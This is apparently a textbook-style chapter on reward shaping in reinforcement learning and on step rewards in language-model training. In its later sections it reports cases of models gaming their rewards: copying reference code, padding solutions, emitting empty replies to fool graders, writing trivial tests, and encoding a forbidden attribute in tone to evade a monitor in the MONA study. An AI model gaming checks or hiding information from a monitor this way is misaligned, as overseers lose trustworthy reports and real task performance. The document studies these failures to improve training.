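
### Fading the advice out

A designer who is sure a shaping term is wrong can delete it. If the term might be right, the designer can let the agent follow it early in training and withdraw it later. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) arrived at this approach in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* after finding a flaw in an earlier one.

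In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed a way to turn any advice into a potential. The agent learns a number Φ for each combination of state and action, under the rule that Φ should equal minus the advice reward for that action plus γ times the next Φ. Rearranging the rule gives

γΦ(next state and action) − Φ(current state and action) = advice reward

Once the potentials have converged, the shaping term therefore equals the advice. It has the form of potential-based shaping, and Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that it carries the same guarantee if all the potentials start at zero.

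The claim fails because these potentials differ between actions. From any moment onward, the shaping terms add up to minus the current Φ. With an ordinary potential, that sum is the same for every action in a state, but here it varies, so the agent has to add Φ back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues had used the initial Φ for this correction, which was zero, so the agent could ignore it. Behboudian and colleagues proved that the correction has to use the current Φ, which stops being zero as soon as the agent learns from the advice.

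They confirmed this on a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and advice that gave a reward of 1 for moves away from it. The corrected method settled on the best policy, but the original never did, even with more random exploration. When the advice pointed towards the goal, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice at all. Positive advice drives Φ steadily down, so the agent adds back a lower value than the one used to shape its earlier rewards, which makes the recommended actions look worse.

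Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the proposed replacement, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of the future task reward and one of the future advice, and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and drops by a fixed amount after every episode until it reaches 0, when only the task reward counts. With the harmful advice on the small grid, the PIES agent found the best policy. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

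The method's weak point is that the designer has to decide how fast the advice should fade. On a grid of four squares, Behboudian and colleagues faded harmful advice over about 5 episodes and good advice over about 50, because they knew which was which. A designer who knew that would delete the harmful advice. They also tested harmful advice only on this grid, where an agent soon reaches the goal by chance. In a long maze, an agent could follow bad advice until it faded and still never have seen the exit, which would leave it with only the original sparse reward.

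Fading the shaping advice also works less well if the agent stops exploring too soon. Fading removes a wrong optimum, but an agent that no longer tries other actions by the time the advice is gone may keep behaving as it did before.

### Learning how far to trust the advice

Fading withdraws good and bad advice at the same speed. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, try to learn which parts of a shaping term are worth keeping. Their agent trains on

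r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

where r is the task reward, f is the designer's shaping term and z is a weight that can differ for every state and action. A weight of 1 uses the shaping term as written, 0 ignores it, and a negative weight turns a bonus into a penalty.

Learning takes place on two levels. On the lower level, the agent improves its policy under the weighted reward. On the upper level, the method adjusts the weights to raise the task return. If a bonus for entering a side room makes the agent reach the exit less often, the method lowers the weight on that bonus.

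The weights affect the task return only through the policy, so the method has to estimate how different weights would have changed what the agent learned. Hu and colleagues offer three approximations, which differ in accuracy and in how much computation they need. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so that the method can calculate their effect directly. The second traces their effect through the most recent policy update, and the third through all the earlier updates as well.

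Hu and colleagues found that their agents learned good policies even when given harmful shaping terms. In some tests, the method even made a harmful term useful. This is possible because a term that is consistently wrong becomes useful when its sign is reversed. Reversing the sign doesn't help if the term is wrong at random, so the best the method can do then is ignore it.

Gupta and colleagues also use two levels, but their method can change more of the reward. In their main example, it learns one weight for the task reward, another for the whole shaping term, and an additional reward function. If the shaping term misleads the agent, the method can set that term's weight to 0. They tested shaping terms of varying quality, some deliberately unhelpful, on tasks from small experiments to complex control problems. They concluded that the method consistently led to good policies.

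Ignoring every shaping term would be safe but useless, so Gupta and colleagues designed their method to favour keeping the helpful ones. The method also chooses the discount factor that the agent learns with, and its upper-level score is the task return minus a penalty that grows with that factor. An agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to later rewards, so it can do well on a long task only if its rewards quickly point to the right action. The penalty therefore favours rewards with what Laud and DeJong called a short horizon.

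The method can also make up for defects in the learning algorithm. Many policy gradient methods leave out part of the discounting that the theory requires, which can lead them to a worse policy. Gupta and colleagues prove that some combination of training reward and discount factor reproduces the correct update. The training reward is in effect fitted to one algorithm, as in the Hungry Thirsty study, but here the fitting is deliberate and the task reward stays separate.

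Both methods change the reward while the agent is learning from it. Gupta and colleagues assume that the algorithm settles on a fixed policy for any given reward, but in practice the weights may change before it settles. Bahrpeyma says it is unresolved how the speed at which a reward adapts relates to the learner's stability.

Other methods don't use the designer's advice. ROSA, which Mguni and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains two agents together. The Shaper decides in which states to add a reward and how much to add, and the Controller learns the task from the combined reward. Because the designer supplies no advice, a designer's false belief can't mislead the system. However, the Shaper has to discover useful states from experience, even when the designer could have pointed them out.

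### The best reward for a limited agent

All these methods train the agent on one reward and judge it by another. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto argued for this separation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They distinguished the reward that an agent learns from and the *fitness* by which the designer judges the result. The best reward is then the one that leads to the most fitness, and it need not be the fitness measure itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes the idea as

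R* = the reward R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

Here A(R) is the policy that a learning procedure produces when it trains on R, F is the fitness of that policy, and E is the average over training runs. If an agent always found the best policy, no other reward would improve on the designer's goal. A real agent has limited time, memory and foresight, so a different reward may lead it to a better policy than it would find by pursuing the goal directly.

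Hungry Thirsty comes from that 2009 paper. In an endless version of the task, the best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found was −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 for neither. Like the participant whose agent kept drinking, they rewarded the agent for quenching its thirst, but by far less:

| Compared with waiting at the water, hungry but not thirsty | Participant's reward | 2009 reward |
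|---|---|---|
| Change per step when hungry and thirsty | −1.3 | −0.04 |
| Change per step when neither hungry nor thirsty | +0.7 | +0.51 |

In the participant's version, each thirsty step on the way back from the food cancels the reward from almost two steps of eating. In the 2009 version, it cancels less than a tenth of the reward from one step. That smaller penalty is enough to direct an agent early in its learning towards the water, but not enough to keep it there.

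The argument also implies that a shaping term can be a mistake for one agent and helpful for another. Booth and colleagues' results support this, since the plain task reward was the best of the 107 rewards for PPO and A2C but not for the other algorithms. Choosing a shaping term to suit the agent is consistent with Knox and colleagues' advice not to adjust the problem to suit the solution, provided the designer changes only the training reward and keeps the measure of success fixed.

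Finding the best reward takes a lot of computation. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried every candidate in a limited set, which is possible when there are only four numbers to set but not when designing a reward for a robot. Newer methods, such as that of Wang and colleagues, use a language model to search for the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such methods and found that these searches can only be as good as the measure of success they use.

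On tasks with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's built-in reward, and human raters judged all nine to be unnatural. The study had only two raters, both of them authors, but policies that the researchers had scripted to hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well as those nine, and rocking in place is clearly not walking. In a separate set of caregiving tasks, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

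Watching the agent doesn't always help. Raters' judgments of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score on simple arm tasks (0.78) but much less on caregiving tasks (0.36), partly because success in caregiving depends on forces that don't show up on video.

### When the task reward never arrives

These methods can't correct a shaping term if the agent never succeeds at the task, even if they measure success perfectly. In Hu and colleagues' method, every change to a weight is proportional to the task return that followed the agent's actions. If the agent has never found the exit of the maze, that return is 0 for every action, so the weights keep their initial values and the agent continues to learn from the designer's original, mistaken shaping term.

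If the task return is 0 under every reward the method tries, Gupta and colleagues' formula can improve the score only through the penalty on the discount factor. The method would then make the agent more short-sighted, which would make the goal of a long maze even harder to reach. A search over whole reward functions has a similar problem, because every candidate scores zero. Fading the advice out doesn't depend on the task return, but after the fade the agent has only the task reward to learn from.

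Rare successes don't help much either. The coin-tosser in the ten-junction maze gets out once in 1,024 episodes on average. If a method adjusted the weights after every 100 episodes, about nine in ten adjustments would be based on batches with no successes. The cart-pole task that Hu and colleagues used also has a sparse reward, −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. But an untrained agent drops the pole every time, and discounting gives a later fall a smaller penalty, so the task return separates good attempts from bad ones from the beginning. Designers usually add a shaping term because the return in their task doesn't do this.

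Starting some episodes close to the goal, as some of the robotics projects did, can help the agent reach it for the first time. From the ninth junction, even the coin-tosser reaches the exit once in four tries, so a two-level method can start correcting the shaping term there. The designer can then move the starting point back towards the entrance. Sibling Rivalry, novelty search and hindsight relabelling may also lead to a first success.

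The preference-order test doesn't have this problem, because the designer can add up the rewards for a successful run that no agent has made yet. In the maze, the designer would compare the total for walking straight out with the total for repeatedly returning to the side room until time runs out. This shows whether leaving earns more reward, though not whether the agent will learn to leave.

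## Rewards for intermediate steps in language-model training

Language models can also train for long periods without earning the task reward. On maths problems and programming tasks, developers check only the result, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running a program's tests. A model may write thousands of words or run dozens of commands before it receives its only score. If it almost never succeeds, developers are tempted to reward the intermediate steps, as robot designers were.

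### When every attempt fails

Many developers use group-based training methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In this policy gradient method, the model attempts the same problem several times, often eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. It then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely. If all eight attempts fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all eight attempts in 92% of groups.

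Partial credit can create differences in reward between attempts that all fail. Suppose seven attempts earn 0 and one earns 0.1 for a promising step. After subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation, that attempt scores about 2.65, exactly what a fully correct attempt would score among seven failures. The step therefore counts as much as a full success in this group, though the designer may have meant it to count for a tenth of one.

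The same arithmetic can reinforce cheating. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics chips. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. When every attempt to write a new program failed, the copies were probably the only attempts with a positive reward, and the division reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could succeed more often without cheating. It still took shortcuts, such as speeding up only the simple operations and leaving the demanding ones unchanged, so they also gave a reward of 0 to any program that called the ready-made operations.

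### Paying a coding agent for activity

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes six attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects, and the full training set had about 280 tasks. The model worked in a sealed environment, where it typed commands, read the output and edited files. A repair counted as successful if it passed the project's own tests at the end.

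The first run rewarded only passing the tests, and in almost every group, every attempt failed. Within 30 training steps, the model's choices had lost nearly all their variety, and its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens (words or word fragments). In the next two runs, Verma added safeguards that prevented this collapse, but the reward did not improve.

In the fourth run, Verma added shaping terms for actions such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a diff (a record of changes to the code). Two failed attempts could now receive different rewards, so the algorithm could compare them, and the run produced the first stable reward signal. The fifth run, on the full set of tasks, collapsed again after about 20 steps. The sixth, with more cautious settings, stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146.

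By then the model was no better at fixing bugs, and only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. The average reward was 0.181 and the maximum about 0.37. If no attempt earned more than that, the attempts that passed a test supplied at most about a tenth of the reward (0.05 × 0.37 ≈ 0.019 of the 0.181 average), and the rest went to attempts that passed no test.

A successful repair involves editing files and running tests, but a model can do both without understanding the bug. When every attempt in a group fails, the one with the most edits and test runs earns the highest reward, and the algorithm has no other information about which attempt was better.

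Verma concludes that shaping helped by giving the algorithm differences to learn from and keeping the run going, but that these particular terms were misaligned because they rewarded activity instead of repair. The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. Verma writes that the model responded with more edits, more test runs and more diffs. But if it had kept getting better at collecting rewards for activity, the average reward should have risen, and it was slightly higher at step 16 (0.196) than at the end. The model may have settled into these habits very early, or it may have learned little.

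The runs also don't isolate the effect of shaping. Verma recommends changing one thing at a time, but the fourth run also changed how the algorithm averages over tokens, and the sixth changed five settings at once. Verma lists other causes, including too few tasks, a single score for about ten turns of work, and a model too small for bugs that span a whole codebase, so a better shaping term might not have been enough. Verma suggests having a stronger model guide the smaller one token by token, but had tested this only on easy maths problems, where the gain was about one percentage point and not statistically significant.

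*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar loophole in a reward for good working habits. One of these habits is repeatedly fixing the code and retrying, which a language model judges from the record of commands. An agent can mislead this judge by running the same test command several times. The paper adds a second score for each command, which is −1 if the command matches a known trick, such as repeating a command or running one that does nothing, and 0 otherwise. The agent can't gain reward from this second score because it is never positive, but the checks catch only known tricks.

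### Graders that score each step

In maths, developers usually get step rewards from a *process reward model*, a second language model that reads the solution so far and scores the latest step. Developers train this model on examples of good and bad steps, labelled either by hand, which is expensive, or by a program.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled solution steps automatically. They had a model finish the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A grader trained on these labels in effect estimates whether the model can still solve the problem from that point, which is closer to value than to reward. A pointless step can score well because it leaves the problem as solvable as before.

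They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on the sum of the step scores plus a reward of 5 for a correct answer. The model learned to pad its solutions. In one example, a short question about a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, then produced steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the model could add any number of them, and the solution's total reward reached 146.

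The padding ruined the model's accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.2% |
| The same, with Clip | 30.3% |
| The same, with Delta | 30.7% |
| The same, with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell even further later on.

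Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so steps that score above the threshold get no reward and steps below it get a negative one. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, and gives the last step nothing. The scores cancel in the total, much as in potential-based shaping, leaving only the first step's score however long the solution is. In artificial tests, more familiar remedies, such as a fixed penalty per step, could still favour repetition over a correct solution.

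The two repairs removed the harm, but together they improved the model's results by less than one percentage point over training on correct answers alone. The combination also usually improved results for five other models, though not on every measure.

The unrepaired grader's failure was surprising because such graders are good at picking the best of several finished solutions. Training is a harder test because it keeps pushing the model toward whatever the grader overrates. Shang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between accuracy and training results in graders that score whole responses. They trained four language models with 13 graders and compared each grader's accuracy with the improvement it produced. The correlation stayed below 0.4, even for an accuracy measure designed to ignore harmless errors, and was sometimes negative.

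### Why DeepSeek gave up on step graders

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists DeepSeek's reasons. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned grader also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and must be retrained separately to stay up to date. For R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that checked the answer and its format.

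*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own report, shows that during training with a learned grader for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The grader did not score individual steps, so this result supports the general worry about learned graders more than the specific objections to scoring steps.

"Inevitably" may be too strong, since Gao and colleagues did stabilise their training. But they also kept a large reward for correct answers throughout, and training on a grader's rewards alone is harder to stabilise.

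### Adding up the scores or taking the worst one

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the problem on adding up the step scores, and propose judging a solution by its worst step instead. Suppose a solution is padded with four restatements of the question, each of which the grader scores at 0.9. The padding adds 3.6 to the summed score, but it cannot raise the score of the worst step.

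| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Correct, with padding | The same, plus four scores of 0.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong third step | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Wrong third step, with padding | The same, plus four scores of 0.9 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| One restatement, then nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, every extra step adds to it, so a padded wrong solution outscores a clean correct one by 6.4 to 3.5. If the reward is the minimum score instead, an extra step can only leave it unchanged or lower it, and one bad step gives the whole solution a low reward. This fits mathematics, where a single error usually makes the answer wrong.

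Using the minimum step score as the reward removes the incentive to pad a solution, but it also rewards stopping early. In the last row, a bare restatement of the problem earns more than a correct solution because it includes no difficult steps that might score low.

Adding up negative scores can also favour stopping early. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. This logarithm is never above zero, so each step lowers the total unless it is certain to be correct. Four steps at a probability of 0.9 total −0.42, while one such step totals −0.11. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists meaningless repetition and taking too few steps among the common ways models exploit these rewards.

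Cheng and colleagues use an algorithm that assigns credit according to the worst step in a solution. That step and every step before it receive the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing. They trained a grader on human-labelled steps and used it to train three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

With the sum of the grader's scores, training collapsed at step 25. The grader scored planning steps higher than attempts to carry out the plan, and the model learned to plan without solving anything. By step 80, one of the 7-billion-parameter models averaged about 30% on five maths tests, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum score, the same model reached 49.3% without seeing any verified answers, compared with 48.3% when trained on verified answers alone. The versions that used the grader also reached a given accuracy on one test in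 about 30% of the training steps needed with verified answers alone.

Those figures come from the best saved version of each model. When Cheng and colleagues kept training with only the grader, the minimum failed too. At about step 270, the grader's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started replying with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The grader processes text from left to right, so it scored these replies as harmless openings and could not detect that nothing would follow. This happened in every experiment that relied on the grader alone, which supports DeepSeek's "inevitably" for that case.

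Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure, and the average rose to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from one test, on which this version scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, all three versions averaged between 45% and 46%. The combination also did best with the other two models, but by only two or three points.

Training could still collapse with verified answers. In one run with doubled step rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and the run collapsed within five training steps. Marking such solutions as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

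### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

A grader can also reward each step by the change in the model's probability of reaching the correct answer, as in *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). Suppose that probability starts at 20%. The first step raises it to 40%, the second only restates the problem, and the third and fourth raise it to 70% and then 100%. The rewards are 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.3. Padding gets no reward, and the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for repairing it.

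As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate steps cancel out of the total, which is 0.8 for any correct solution and −0.2 for any failed one. An algorithm that credited each step with all the rewards after it would therefore learn nothing extra from these rewards. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own change, on top of the usual credit for the final answer, so a good step in a failed solution can still become more likely.

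The probability has to belong to some particular solver, which they call the *prover*. Using the model itself as the prover gains nothing, because a standard policy gradient already measures each step against the model's own chances. A very strong prover is no better, since it can recover from almost any step. Suppose one good step raises the model's own chance from 5% to 20%. If the prover is the same model with several attempts, and one correct attempt is enough, the step's reward depends on how many attempts it gets:

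| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 19% | 59% | 0.40 |
| 32 | 81% | 99.9% | 0.19 |
| 128 | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 0.001 |

A moderately strong prover separates good steps from bad ones most clearly. It must also roughly agree with the model being trained about which steps are good, or its rewards will conflict with the reward for the final answer. In the experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for training a 9-billion-parameter model.

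With these rewards, both models ended over 7% more accurate than with rewards for final answers alone, and they reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. They also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. These gains are much larger than those Gao and colleagues found, but the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

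Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's probability of success after each step, instead of how much the step changed that probability. The model then began every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step earned a high reward because a strong prover was likely to succeed after it, although the prover had been just as likely to succeed before it. Correct solutions would have earned more, but the model never returned to producing them, and the same thing happened in several runs. Setlur and colleagues call this a local optimum. In the main text, they describe such models as only rephrasing the question, but the four printed examples also attempt a solution, and one gets the right answer.

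### Approval as a safety measure

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also limits how far ahead the algorithm looks when it credits a step, but does so for safety. The aim is to prevent plans in which an early step makes a later one score well in a way that the overseer cannot detect. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an overseer judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task. Training teaches the agent to maximise the reward for its current action, including this approval, and ignore all later rewards. The agent can still learn to work towards a distant goal, but only by steps that the overseer considers sensible.

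In one experiment, a language-model agent first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write very simple tests, which its code could pass without solving the full problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards and differed from ordinary training only in that the reward for the code did not affect how the agent learned to write tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code was better.

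In the second experiment, the agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without that information.

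The approval itself may have mattered little in this case. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent got more reward for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspect that the model already tended to leave nationality out. In both experiments, language models stood in for human overseers as judges, so the experiments test the short horizon more than they test human judgement.

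A short horizon also removes the incentive to stay in a useful state. In the three-state example, staying in the middle state leads to a value of 18.63 and moving on leads to 19.81, so an agent that compares only its next states will move on. Later rewards do not count, so the agent gains nothing by collecting the 18.63 repeatedly.

MONA limits performance because an agent trained this way will not learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts at first took for a mistake. They accept this limit to avoid bad strategies that are equally hard to recognise. But they do not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, for which they think better monitoring would be enough. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code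 that just stores the expected test outputs.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judge in the loan task with the result of letting a frozen model make the decision, the agent again learned to pass on nationality through tone. Setlur and colleagues deliberately use a similar reward, scoring a step by whether another model can finish from it. Their approach suits mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a surprising step that works is welcome. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with tasks where the check can be fooled, so a reward based on results can teach the agent to fool it.

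### Step rewards in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, researchers still used step rewards but tended to make them secondary to checking the final result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes step rewards as helpful for long reasoning but vulnerable to models that learn to sound correct. It notes that combining them with rewards for the final result is hard to calibrate and can produce conflicting signals.

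*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward in which the final answer overrides the step scores. In its example, a calculus problem with the answer 117, a correct answer earns 1 regardless of its steps. The answer 118, which results from one specific oversight at the end, earns 0.6. Only other answers receive a score for their steps. Models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit, so the grader deducts 0.3 for repetition. According to the paper, this reward helps models that almost never solve the problem at first. But someone has to work out the typical near miss for each problem, which would be difficult for thousands of problems.

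Some developers give step rewards only when the result is right. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a code-generation method that rewards the reasoning only if the finished program works. Verma similarly advises making other rewards depend on correctness once a model starts to exploit them. This prevents a model from earning rewards for steps that lead to a wrong result, but it also brings back the original difficulty, because when all eight attempts in a group fail, they all earn zero again.

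Another option is to fade out the step rewards, as Behboudian and colleagues did with advice. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this on an agent that edits videos. With a constant weight on the step rewards, the agent's step reward kept rising after update 30 while its reward for finished work fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. With the weight reduced to zero between updates 20 and 30, the agent averaged 0.568 on the first three types of task, barely above the 0.559 of an agent that had never received step rewards. The faded rewards did encourage longer reasoning and more frequent reflection.
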